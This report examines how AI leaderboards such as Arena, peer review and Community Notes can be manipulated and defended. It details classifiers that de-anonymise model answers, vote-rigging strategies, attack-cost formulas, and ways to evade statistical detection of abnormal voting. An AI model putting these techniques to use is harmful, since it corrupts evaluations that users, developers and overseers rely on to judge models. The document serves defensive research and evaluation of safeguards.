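# AI-Generated Manipulation of Human Voting and Review: Evidence and Defences

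## How voting and review systems work and three ways to corrupt them

Many websites and institutions rely on users or volunteers to judge what is good, true or worth publishing. Votes rank AI models, ratings decide which corrections appear under social media posts, reviewers recommend which scientific papers a conference should accept, and written comments inform new regulations. These systems work only if the votes, reviews and comments come from the people they appear to come from, and those people judge for themselves. Generative AI, which is software that produces text or images on request, can undermine both conditions by supplying convincing fake participants and by writing content that misleads real ones.

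The evidence is stronger for some of these attacks than for others. In simulations, a few hundred to a few thousand forged votes were enough to move an AI model up or down a public ranking. Investigators have caught researchers posing as someone else to review their own papers. Neither attack needed generative AI. It is less clear how much AI-written persuasion changes the votes people cast in such systems, because researchers have measured it less directly, for instance through changes of opinion in the laboratory.

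### Four systems that depend on human judgement

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models built from users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The models' names appear only after the vote. Anyone may take part and, according to Arena's *FAQ*, may vote as often as they like, though only votes cast while the models are anonymous count. The site uses a formula called the Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes into one strength score per AI model. If two AI models have scores a and b, the formula puts the chance that the first beats the second at eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.1 gives about 75%. The software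 chooses the scores that best fit all the recorded votes.

Arena counts more than 82 million votes, but a model can enter the ranking with as few as 1,000, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and the rank of a model with few votes is easier to change. A high rank affects which model people choose and a company's publicity, funding and eventually revenue, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking*. Investors have valued Arena itself at $3.1 billion, according to the TechCrunch figures in UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

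Crowdsourced fact-checking relies on volunteers to correct misleading posts. On X, and on Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads, the feature is called Community Notes. Contributors write short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate each note as helpful or not. Both companies score notes with a bridging algorithm, which rewards notes approved by people who usually disagree with each other, so a simple majority is not enough. Meta's *Community Notes*, a policy page updated in September 2026, limits rating to adults who have an account in good standing that is more than six months old, and a verified phone number or two-factor login. They must submit ten ratings before their ratings count. X publishes its algorithm and the data behind it, so outsiders can audit the system or test attacks on it.

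A published note appears as a label under the post and, on Meta's platforms, does not reduce the post's reach. The notes still matter because they have replaced Meta's third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta is also testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where fact-checking continues for now. It says it will publish notes and move away from fact-checkers there only once it is confident that the feature works well.

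In scientific peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before publication, and the decisions can shape their careers. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at computer science conferences. Organisers recruit reviewers through open online forms or from profiles on a reviewing platform. Reviewers then "bid" for the papers they would like to judge, and an algorithm assigns papers using those bids and each reviewer's publication record. Some AI conferences receive tens of thousands of submissions, accept roughly 15–25% of them, and must find a comparable number of reviewers within days. Since each paper goes to only a handful of reviewers, one dishonest reviewer has far more influence than one dishonest voter on a leaderboard. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has some protection against this,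 because a senior reviewer called an area chair weighs the scores alongside their own assessment, the authors' response and the discussion.

Public consultations are the loosest of the four. A government body publishes a draft rule or plan and invites written comments, usually from anyone. Officials ought to weigh the arguments and do not formally count votes, but campaigners and journalists do count comments, and a flood of similar ones can pass for public opinion. The attacker wants to change the regulation, or at least to create a false impression of what the public wants.

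### Three routes of attack

A restaurant owner who writes ten glowing reviews under ten invented names is forging voters. Each invented customer is a sockpuppet, an account whose controller pretends it belongs to an independent person. Using the ten together is a Sybil attack, in which someone controls many accounts to gain influence in a system that counts them as separate people. Each of the ten ratings is a forged vote, one cast by an account whose controller wants a particular result, whatever the merits of the thing being judged.

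These terms overlap but differ. An employee of an AI company who always votes for the company's model from a single genuine account casts forged votes without a sockpuppet, and no identity check would stop it. The employee must first work out which anonymous answer came from the company's model, which researchers call de-anonymisation. In peer review, a sockpuppet may use a real person's name. Shah and colleagues describe researchers who signed up as reviewers under another scientist's identity, got their own papers to review, and praised them.

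Now suppose the restaurant owner spreads a false story that a rival failed a hygiene inspection. Diners who believe it mark the rival down in good faith. They cast persuaded votes, meaning sincere votes by real people whose judgement misleading content has shifted. Checks on accounts don't catch these votes because the voters are who they claim to be. Persuasion is a normal part of any vote and counts as corruption here only when the content misleads people, so persuaded votes are harder to distinguish from legitimate ones than forged votes are.

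Sockpuppets can also be used to persuade people, without voting. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of synthetic consensus, agreement that looks independent but comes from coordinated accounts. They argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. They also argue that a crowd's average judgement is reliable only when its members judge independently, so fake accounts that sway those members make the crowd less accurate even if they cast no votes.

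The remaining route is to influence what gets judged or who judges it. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT found that companies privately tested several versions of a model on the leaderboard and published only the best result. Meta tested at least 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. This improves a company's ranking without influencing any judge, because every score contains some luck and the best of many scores is likely to be one of the luckier ones. In the researchers' experiments, submitting ten near-identical versions could raise a model's score by around 100 points.

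LMArena disputed the study's claims. Its current rules still let a company test several variants, but the platform marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until it has enough new votes. That should remove much of the effect of luck, provided the new votes outweigh the old ones.

Fleisig and colleagues add two variants that an outsider could use, which are to enter extra models that lose to the favourite but beat its rivals, or to ask questions only in an area where the favourite excels, such as a particular language. Neither requires generative AI, and nor does the equivalent in peer review, which is to steer the assignment of papers to reviewers. A dishonest reviewer can bid for a chosen paper, or adjust their profile so that the matching algorithm assigns it to them. Members of a collusion ring, a group of reviewers who secretly favour each other's work, also need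 to be assigned the right papers.

### What generative AI makes cheaper

A team from Google and four universities wrote the price of an attack as a formula in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The attack cost, meaning what an attacker must spend on accounts, actions and tools to obtain a chosen result, is

⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

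where N is the number of actions (votes or questions), m is the number of actions that the platform permits per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The three costs are those of one account, of one action, and of a tool that recognises the target model's answers. Take an invented campaign of 10,000 actions. With a rate limit (a cap on how many actions one account may take in a given time) that allows 100 actions per account, the attacker needs 100 accounts. If the platform lowers the limit to 10, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts and pays ten times as much for them, while the actions themselves cost what they did before.

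Generative AI mostly cuts the cost of an action, and only where the action involves writing. Schroeder and colleagues expect that one operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with a lasting identity and memory, its own tone, and irregular posting times around the clock. The variety matters because methods for detecting coordinated accounts generally look for activity too similar to be independent. Human-run campaigns are limited by cost and pace. In the 2016 Twitter operation run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Any claim that AI would have changed that outcome is a projection, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional.

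How much AI helps an attacker therefore depends on how much text a vote requires. A comment in a public consultation is all text and a peer review is mostly text, but a vote on a leaderboard is a click. A chatbot would have added little to the Google team's attack, which used a standard statistical classifier that counted words to recognise models and cost an estimated $440 to build.

Language models are less help to an attacker in obtaining accounts. A model cannot issue a phone number that receives verification codes or a university email address. It also cannot make a new account six months old, although it can keep the account looking active while the attacker waits and produce the ten ratings that Meta requires. Stronger checks, up to proof of personhood (a way to show that an account belongs to one real person, ideally without revealing who), aim to make accounts harder to obtain.

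But a barrier that AI cannot lower may already be low. Shah and colleagues report on 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities, 92 of which had working email addresses at reputed universities. In many cases the impostor had used a common university service that lets members and visitors create extra addresses, and had chosen one resembling another person's name. Shah and colleagues mention no use of AI, and anyone who had the right login, or a helper with one, could do this by hand.

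### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most of what researchers know about leaderboards comes from simulations that add forged votes to an archive of real ones and recompute the ranking. The Google team did this with a log of 1.7 million votes and found that roughly a thousand forged votes could alter the leaderboard. This is solid evidence about the ranking formula but weaker evidence about the live site, because the simulation assumed that the attacker would recognise the target model 95% of the time and get past the site's existing bot protection.

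Some simulations also use an invented figure for the attackers' share of the electorate. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a simulated version of the system stopped publishing the targeted notes altogether once coordinated bad raters made up about 20% of all raters. The simulation does not test whether anyone could recruit that many.

Mathematical analysis can cover every attack of a given type, including those nobody has thought to simulate. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, prove how many corrupted votes a claim such as "model A leads model B" can withstand. They calculate that, on real Arena votes, the lead of one clearly separated model over another survives about 2,000 forged votes. The proof holds only under its assumptions. Their certificate against invented votes does not hold against an attacker who can alter genuine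 votes after seeing them, which requires a stricter certificate. The platform also cannot observe how many votes an attacker has corrupted, so the guarantee is always "true, unless more than this many votes are false". *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which studies how coordinated accounts can fabricate agreement between opposing camps, is also limited because it analyses the core calculation in Community Notes but not the extra components that companies run on top of it to prevent abuse.

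Neither method can measure persuasion, because a recorded vote does not show what the voter would have done without the misleading content. Measuring persuasion takes an experiment in which researchers randomly assign participants to see the content or not and then compare their judgements, so that a difference can be attributed to the content. Laboratory results may not carry over to real platforms, however. Schroeder and colleagues cite work in which AI-written text shifted deep-seated beliefs in a laboratory, where participants actually read the text. On a real platform most people may never see it, as the 2016 Twitter operation illustrates.

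Of these methods, only case reports show that an attack has happened outside a study. Staff at OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that runs reviewing for over 2,000 conferences and workshops, found the 94 fake reviewer profiles through time-consuming investigations. These profiles prove that the attack gets past real checks, but they don't show how common it is. Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025) reports that staff searched thousands of profiles, but dividing 94 by that total gives only the share that staff caught, which may be far below the share that were fake. There were about 104 fake profiles if investigators catch nine in ten and 940 if they catch one in ten, and the published report would look the same in either case.

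Case reports include only the attacks that someone detected. In peer review, an undetected impostor may also be invited again, since many conferences import their reviewer lists from earlier years. The impostors whom investigators catch are probably the careless ones, so the absence of AI from the reviewer cases is only weak evidence that attackers are not using it. Similarly, Chatbot Arena told the Google team that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, but how reassuring that is depends on how well it can detect manipulation.

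## Simulated vote rigging on AI leaderboards

An attacker who wants to push a model up an AI leaderboard needs accounts to vote from. Most published attacks also need a classifier, a program that identifies which model wrote an anonymous answer. The attacker casts the votes directly and doesn't need to persuade other voters. Researchers have simulated such attacks since 2024, and the results depend as much on the ranking formula as on the attacker's tools.

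### How votes become a ranking

The Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that a model with score a beats one with score b, can also be written as

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. When the scores fit the recorded votes best, each model's predicted number of wins across all its contests equals its actual number, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Arena converts the scores to a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

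Suppose three models, A, B and C, have competed in pairs, and each pair has met 100 times. A and B split their contests evenly, A beats C 60 to 40, and B beats C 62 to 38. Out of 200 contests each, A has won 110, B 112 and C 78, so B ranks first. If C's score is set at zero, the best-fitting scores are about 0.461 for B and 0.434 for A, a gap of about five points on Arena's scale.

If four votes for C over B are then added, B has won 62 of 104 contests against C, or 59.6%, just below A's 60%. Since A and B are level against each other, their records against C decide the order. A takes first place with a score of 0.400 to B's 0.395, even though none of the four votes involved A. Both scores fall because C now looks like a stronger opponent, but B's falls further.

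By the same calculation, three extra votes for A over B would also have put A first, as would six for A over C. Votes for A over C are the least efficient because A already has a higher score than C, and an expected win shifts the scores less than an upset does. An attacker who supports A can therefore use almost any contest, including those without A.

Fleisig and colleagues connect this weakness to the Borda count, an old election rule in which voters rank all the candidates, who earn more points the higher they are ranked. Earlier work had shown that a Bradley-Terry fit implicitly orders candidates as a Borda count would, by their average chance of being preferred to the others. Under both methods, the order of two candidates can depend on how each fares against a third. This has caused problems in Kiribati, a Pacific state that uses the Borda count for some of its elections. Fleisig and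 colleagues cite research documenting tactical voting there and the nomination of extra candidates to help a favourite.

Arena keeps the models anonymous so that voters can't favour a particular company. A dishonest voter who can't identify the models can still change the ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models and replaced 10% of them with random votes, such as bored visitors might cast. Two of the three models they followed moved five places, one up and one down. To choose which models rise or fall, an attacker has to identify them or find a method that works without identifying them.

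### Recognising the author of an answer

On a text leaderboard the attacker chooses the question, which makes models much easier to recognise. The crudest approach is to ask the models who they are. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the Google team's paper, describes tests of five such questions. "Who are you?" identified 13 of the 21 models in the full results more than 90% of the time, but it failed every time for two others. The answer usually reveals only a family name such as Llama, and Arena already discards votes when an answer mentions a model's name.

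Writing habits are a better clue to which model wrote an answer. The researchers put the same question to each of 22 models 50 times and counted the words in the answers. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that weighs these counts, to distinguish the target model's answers from the other models' answers. In the reported results for ordinary English questions, it was right 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would score 50%. Answer length alone gave 63% to 78%. Accuracy was higher for questions about mathematics or programming and for questions in other languages, and with the best questions it passed 95% for most models.

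Collecting the sample answers costs at most $2.20 per question, or $440 for the 200 questions the team used.

A developer who wants to promote its own model has more information for identifying that model's answers. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see the probability the target model gives to each possible next word. Their test measures how many of the words in an answer were likely choices for the target model. Across three target models, it correctly identified 91% to 100% of the target's answers and rejected 87% to 90% of answers by other models. The questions came from ordinary Arena visitors, so the attacker did not need to choose them.

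Outsiders are worse at identifying which model wrote an answer when they cannot choose the question or collect many samples. Fleisig and colleagues tried to do this for ordinary Arena questions by comparing each answer with one new answer from the candidate model. For three OpenAI models, roughly 40% to 50% of their guesses were right, compared with 25% by chance. For most of the models whose internals are public, they were right more than 80% of the time because they could use word probabilities, as Zhao and colleagues did.

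Image generators are easier to recognise than chatbots, even when the leaderboard sets the prompts. Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, generated more than 150,000 pictures with 19 models, using 280 prompts from the image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They converted each picture into a list of numbers with CLIP, a program that gives similar lists to pictures with similar content, and averaged the lists for each model and prompt. They then attributed each unlabelled picture to the model with the closest average.

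The method identified the right model about 87% of the time, against 5% for guessing. Accuracy was 57% with one sample picture per model and levelled off after 10 to 15 pictures. It works because a model tends to produce similar pictures each time it gets the same prompt, while other models produce different ones. The method confused two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 only about 3% of the time. When the attacker could choose the prompt, accuracy rose to about 99%.

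Naseh and colleagues tested only identification and did not simulate any votes. Unlike the word-counting classifier, their method requires the attacker to generate new pictures for every new prompt. At ten pictures from each of 19 models, that is 190 pictures for one contest. The attack needs generative AI only to reproduce the output of the leaderboard's own models.

### The number of votes needed

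The Google team's simulated attacker repeatedly opens contests, votes for or against the target model when the classifier detects it, and otherwise leaves without voting. The team used an archive of 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, assumed that the classifier is right 95% of the time, and recomputed the ranking after every 1,000 contests. They counted both the votes cast on the target and the interactions, which include every contest the attacker opened, with or without a vote. There are far more interactions than votes because the site picks models more or less at random.

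| Simulated move | Genuine votes on the model | Forged votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th place to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 5th place to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 3rd place down to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th place to 79th | 2,443 | 1,304 | 85,000 |

A model with many genuine votes is hard to move up or down the rankings. The third-placed model, an early version of GPT-4o, had the most votes in the top five, and pushing it down one place took as many forged votes as lifting the fifth-placed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the top. The last-placed model had so few votes that 1,304 forged ones raised it 50 places.

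The attack takes more work than the number of forged votes suggests. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 interactions, equal to about 12% of the number of votes in the archive. The average user in the archive had cast 3.5 votes, so an attacker who wanted every account to look average would need about 59,000 accounts. At 100 interactions per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts.

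The published vote counts may also be too low. In most cases they come to roughly 1.5% of the interactions, about how often one model out of 129 appears when the site draws two at random. But a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time should wrongly detect the target in about 5% of the other contests. That would mean some 10,000 mistaken votes in the attack on first place, more than three times the number of useful ones, and the published counts appear to leave them out. The team measured the classifier's 95% accuracy on a test in which half the answers came from the target, a far larger share than an attacker would meet on the site.

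The classifier's accuracy had a fairly small effect on the number of votes needed. Raising the last-placed model 50 places took 1,246 votes with a perfect classifier and 1,383 with one that was right 90% of the time, although the number of interactions grew from 80,000 to 100,000.

Zhao and colleagues, whose paper appeared a month before the Google team's, ran a simpler version of this attack. They gave the attacker 10% of the 55,000 votes in their archive, and each of the three target models rose at least four places. They justified this large share by assuming that the site shows new models more often than others, and a small live test supported the assumption. In October 2024 they used a program to send 100 queries to Chatbot Arena, passed its bot checks, and cast only ties to avoid distorting the ranking. A fifth of the answers came from two models that their developer released two days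 later.

At that rate, each of the two appeared in about one contest in five, compared with about one in 65 under random drawing, so an attacker promoting a new model would waste far fewer interactions. A new model also has few genuine votes to outweigh. Frequent sampling may expose some established models too. The Decoder, citing the study that criticised private testing, reports that Google's and OpenAI's models had the highest maximum sampling rates on the site, at over 34%.

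### Votes in contests without the target

In the simulations so far, the attacker wastes nearly every contest they open. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who uses every contest by exploiting the effect in the example of A, B and C. They argue, in what they call an informal proof, that once the archive is large enough to connect all the models through shared opponents, a vote in any contest shifts every model's score. A shift in score changes the ranking only if a rival is close enough to overtake, so the attacker casts whichever vote most improves the target's position relative to the model directly above it.

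A simulation using about 1.7 million Arena votes covering 129 models compared an attacker who used every contest with one who concentrated on contests that included the target model. After 20,000 forged votes, the target models had risen about ten places on average with the first attacker and about four with the second. In a harsher test, the site never showed the target. The target still rose five or six places when the attacker used every contest, but did not rise when the attacker relied on seeing it.

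Min and colleagues count every contest as a vote, so their 20,000 votes correspond to the Google team's interactions. They mention gains from only hundreds of forged votes in their abstract, but the smallest number in their detailed results is 5,000, which raised a model from 92nd place to 87th. That is an average of 1,000 votes per place, so hundreds may be enough where a rival is very close.

This more efficient attack requires the attacker to recognise every model on the leaderboard, not just the target. For a more realistic test, Min and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older language model that analyses text but does not write it, to tell 25 models apart. Tested on 1,000 answers per model, it named the right model about 79% of the time. They then simulated an attack on a small leaderboard with those 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The target gained an average of five places when the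 attacker had access to the voting archive, and three when the attacker could see only the published scores. It gained fewer than two when the attacker recognised it perfectly but voted only in contests that included it.

They also collected answers from three models through Chatbot Arena itself, and RoBERTa identified between 22 and 30 out of every 30. This is better evidence than a test on answers the researchers generated themselves, but these contests were side by side, and three models are a small sample of those on the site.

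Fleisig and colleagues ran a similar attack on a smaller archive of about 100,000 votes and 55 models, with up to 10,000 forged votes. When their attacker calculated the best choice for every contest, models rose by up to 20 places, and eight models could reach the top five. They also tried a rule that needs much less computation: vote for the target whenever it appears, and otherwise for the worse answer. This raised models by at most 15 places, but 15 models could reach the top five. A rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 forged votes, or 2% of the total.

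Some models are much easier to move up the leaderboard than others. The number of rivals within 50 points above the target mattered most in this attack, because when there are many, a small rise in score carries the target past several at once. These figures assume that the attacker can recognise the target, and Fleisig and colleagues were less successful at this with OpenAI's models.

### Extra models and chosen questions

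The largest effect that Fleisig and colleagues report comes from combining the two tactics mentioned earlier, entering extra models and choosing questions that suit the favourite. This combination does not require recognising any model.

For the extra models, they picked the existing model whose presence helped the target most and added up to ten copies of it, assuming each copy would win and lose as the original had. The copies raise the target's rank by pushing its rivals down. In the best result, a model rose from 19th place to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was under three. The attacker needs permission to enter models and enough genuine votes on them, but no fake voters.

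Ordinary changes in the line-up have a similar but milder effect. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from the archive and found that some of the remaining models moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of contests at random produced only some of this movement. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which other models the operator includes, even if nobody is cheating.

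The researchers added up to 10,000 contests in the language in which the target model ranked highest. Prompts in Hungarian lifted Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and prompts in Croatian lifted a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd. When they sorted questions by type instead, such as creativity or mathematics, the largest gain was 14 places, so the attack doesn't depend on language. Every vote can be an honest judgement of two answers, because the attacker biases the result through the choice of questions.

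Luck probably inflates these gains. The simulation copied existing contests instead of collecting new answers in Hungarian or Croatian, and a language qualified with as few as 20 contests. A model that won most of 20 contests by luck would look like a specialist, and copying those contests thousands of times would raise its rank. Consistent with this, the gains tended to be smaller for models whose best language had more recorded contests. In a live attack, new contests would bring the model's results closer to its real ability, so some of the gain would disappear.

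Combining two tactics, entering extra models and choosing the questions, raised one model by 45 places in a ranking of 55. Only nine models gained more than ten places, so the 45-place gain is an extreme case and a poor guide to the typical effect. A chatbot could make the attack easier by writing the thousands of questions it needs.

Fleisig and colleagues tested how the attacks scale by repeating them on archives from a quarter to twice the original size. Forging the same percentage of votes produced about the same rise, so the number of forged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. However, they made the larger archives by resampling the same 100,000 votes, which keeps the gaps between models the same. On a real leaderboard, those gaps may change as votes accumulate and new models arrive.

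### How much carries over to the live site

The simulations fit small leaderboards best. According to Fleisig and colleagues, LMArena's coding and search rankings have about as many votes as their archive, while the main text ranking has more than 5 million. At the same percentage, rising two or three places in the main ranking would take up to 100,000 votes, and the Google team's attack on first place would go from 206,000 interactions to about 600,000. The 100,000 and 600,000 figures are extrapolations, and the second would be much too high for a newly released model, because the site shows new models more often.

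A ranking is easier to manipulate when the models' scores are close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes how researchers at MIT and IBM Research changed the top model in a ranking by deleting two of 57,477 votes. Nobody outside the company can delete votes from Arena's archive, so this is not a practical attack, but a few forged votes could also reverse a lead that narrow. The clearly separated lead that Khosravi and Huo analysed could withstand about 2,000 forged votes.

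Almost all of this research took place away from the live site. The exceptions are the 100 queries by Zhao and colleagues and the answers that Min and colleagues collected to test their classifier, and neither changed a ranking. Offline simulations treat the archived votes as honest, so they would miss any forged votes already there. They also usually leave out other visitors, who keep voting during an attack. When Min and colleagues added as many as 100,000 votes from such visitors, the target lost only about one place. The tests of defences address how well the platform's filters and account checks hold back an attacker.

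The Google team also used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which newer ones have since replaced. An attacker today would have to collect new samples with each release, and nobody has shown in these studies that current models are as easy to tell apart. There is some reason to expect that they are, since the differences come from training data and design choices, which still vary between companies. Min and colleagues also added five models that their classifier had never seen, and their attack still did better than one that voted only in contests involving the target model.

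No one has documented a successful attack of this kind on Chatbot Arena. Its developers knew of no attempt as of January 2025, according to the Google team's paper, which three members of the Arena team helped to write. The Arena team had known about the vulnerability since August 2024 and had been working on protections, so they had reason to look for attempts, but they also had an interest in reporting none.

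The best-documented disputes since then have been about how companies test and tune the models they submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised private testing. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to voters, which ranked second, and that LMArena tightened its rules. Neither practice involved forged votes, and a company that can raise its rank within the rules, or close to them, has less reason to pay for thousands of accounts.

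## Tests of defences for AI leaderboards

No leaderboard open to the public can rule out vote rigging, because an attacker with enough money can hire real people to vote. The Google paper *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concedes this and judges a defence by how much it adds to the attacker's costs. By that standard, the evidence is uneven. Arena already uses several defences but publishes no measure of how well they work. Researchers have simulated several more offline, and for others they offer only a cost estimate or a proposal.

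### The price of an attack

The formula for attack cost,

⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

adds the costs of accounts, of actions and of the classifier that recognises the target model's answers. On a site with no limits a single account is enough, and an action costs close to nothing unless the site makes it harder. The attacker pays for the classifier once, however many votes follow.

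Without defences, almost all of the attacker's cost is for the classifier. The Google team allowed up to 512 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge for text) for each sample answer. At the highest prices they faced, 50 answers to a question cost about 13 cents from a commercial model and 5 cents from a freely downloadable one. Using ten commercial models and twenty downloadable ones brings the cost to the $2.20 per question and $440 in total given earlier. These figures assume a site with no protection, but Chatbot Arena always had some.

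Now take the simulated attack that lifted the fifth-placed model to first place in 206,000 interactions, and suppose that each account may perform 100. The attacker's bill becomes

2,060 × c_account + 206,000 × c_action + $440

The Google team give no price for an account or for solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs), so the formula leaves both as symbols. This attacker's total cost rises by $2,060 for each dollar added to the price of an account, or for each cent added to the price of an action.

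If the site also rejects questions that someone has used before, the attacker needs a new question, new sample answers and a newly trained classifier for every interaction. At $2.20 each, 206,000 interactions cost about $453,000, roughly a thousand times the cost without defences. Accounts would have to cost $220 each to add the same amount.

The calculation assumes that the site draws models evenly, that the classifier is right 95% of the time, that the limit of 100 applies for the life of an account, and that the site catches none of the accounts.

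### Login and rate limits

A login requirement makes each account more expensive for an attacker, who must obtain an email address, phone number or social media profile for it. Most honest users already have one, so they pay nothing extra. The Google team call a login requirement the most effective way to raise the cost per account but do not test it, and the added cost depends on which credential the site accepts. Arena (2026) accepts a Google account or an email address confirmed through a link, refuses temporary addresses and does not ask for a phone number. A later section covers how well such identity checks work in general.

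Arena also lets people use part of the site, including the rankings, without an account. They must log in to use Image Arena and Video Arena, the sections for comparing generated pictures and videos; Direct mode, where the user chats with a chosen model; and Side by Side mode, where the user picks both models. An attacker targeting the text ranking may therefore not need an account, unless Arena discards or tightly limits votes from logged-out visitors. Whether it does either is unclear from its instructions for new users. An account takes an attacker more effort to set up, but it also comes with higher rate limits.

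Rate limits cap m, the number of actions per account. The Google team suggest setting the limit from the behaviour of genuine users, for instance at the median. The average user in their archive cast 3.5 votes, and with a limit of three the attack on first place would need 68,667 accounts. Such a limit would also restrict the site's most active voters. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* records a session with 118 votes, so even a limit of 100 would have cut off at least one user.

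Real limits usually reset after a while, so they slow an attack down without capping its size. If an account may perform 100 actions a day and the attacker is willing to wait 30 days, m is 3,000 and the attack needs 69 accounts instead of 2,060. Arena's limits appear to work this way. Arena (2026) describes limits on each model and on chats overall but doesn't publish the numbers. It tells users who reach a limit to wait, and they can't buy an exemption.

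The main objection to compulsory login is that it would change who votes and how. The Google team raise this objection, noting that people may behave differently once they no longer feel anonymous. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of Direct sessions, whose users are all logged in, into contests between two randomly drawn models, and since 12 May it has counted the votes. These contests begin in the middle of a conversation and lean towards longer and harder questions, programming, and tasks with detailed instructions.

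The voters also showed two new biases. They favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry calculation so that the biases no longer affect the models' scores.

Comparing Direct mode users with other visitors is a poor test of login, because the two groups differ in more than having an account. For example, Direct mode users came to work with a particular model. The comparison still shows that different groups of voters bring different questions and habits, and that an operator can correct for a habit it has measured. Arena could compare logged-in and logged-out votes on the same models before making login compulsory. A ranking based only on logged-in voters would still be valid, but it would describe the preferences of a different group, and its scores would not be directly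 comparable with the old ones.

### CAPTCHAs and repeated questions

Requiring a CAPTCHA for every vote or question makes an attack more expensive, because automated solving services charge for each puzzle. At one cent per puzzle, the attack on first place would cost $2,060 more, and at ten cents, $20,600 more. The puzzles would also take up honest users' time and annoy them. The voter who cast 118 votes in one session would have had to solve 118 puzzles. The Google team did not measure how many users would give up.

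Rejecting repeated questions, or giving them less weight, looks far more expensive for the attacker on paper. The $453,000 figure shrinks under inspection, though.

The defence is weaker if the site compares only questions that come with a vote. In the simulated attack, only 3,127 of the 206,000 interactions ended in a vote for the target. The attacker could keep the same question until the target appeared and would need a new one only after voting. Questions would then cost about $6,900, or $29,000 including the roughly 10,000 mistaken votes implied by a 5% error rate. To impose the full $453,000 cost, the site must also penalise repeated questions from contests in which nobody voted.

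The estimate of $2.20 per question is also too high. It covers 50 answers from each of 30 models, which the researchers needed because they studied many targets. They trained each classifier on only 100 answers, half from its target and half from a mixture of the other models. An attacker with one target could buy just those 100 answers for at most 26 cents a question, or about $53,000 for 206,000 questions.

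For some attackers, the rule makes manipulation no harder. The Google team point out that it may fail when a model is easy to recognise by other means, such as a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in its text). A developer who sells access to its model can log every answer the model gives and look up the answers that appear on the leaderboard, so it needs no classifier. The developer also has the strongest motive to raise the model's rank. Fleisig and colleagues recognised downloadable models from word probabilities, which also requires no training for each question.

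Arena uses a rule of this kind. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it strengthened its filter for repeated conversations in July 2025. The filter counts how often each prompt occurs using hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Ordinary hashes change completely when a single character changes, so a reworded question counts as new unless the operator standardises the text first. A chatbot can easily reword questions, and a classifier trained on the original wording might still work, though the Google team did not test that.

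### Statistical tests for abnormal voting

The defences so far treat all accounts alike. A site can also look for accounts that vote strangely. Genuine voters disagree a good deal, but they prefer stronger models more often than weaker ones, so an operator can estimate from past votes how likely an ordinary user is to cast any given vote. Multiplying these probabilities over an account's votes gives the likelihood L of its whole record. The test statistic is

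T = −2 ln L

which is larger the more surprising the votes are. The operator then simulates many ordinary users who cast the same number of votes, and finds the share of them whose T is at least as large. The Google team flag an account if that share is below 1%.

Suppose an account votes in ten contests, each between two models 100 points apart, so the stronger model should win 64% of the time. An account that backs the weaker model four times has a T of 13.5, which is typical. One that backs it nine times has a T of 19.3, which ordinary users reach or exceed only about seven times in 10,000, so the test flags it. Random clicking is harder to catch. The test would flag it only about 5% of the time after ten votes and about two-thirds of the time after 100.

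In simulation, the test could identify an attacker who always voted for the target and chose at random in other contests. It failed against one who used the leaderboard's published scores to make the other votes look normal, which requires no AI. When the site draws models evenly from 129, the target appears in about one contest in 65, so a hundred votes from such an account include one or two for the target and about 98 that look like ordinary votes.

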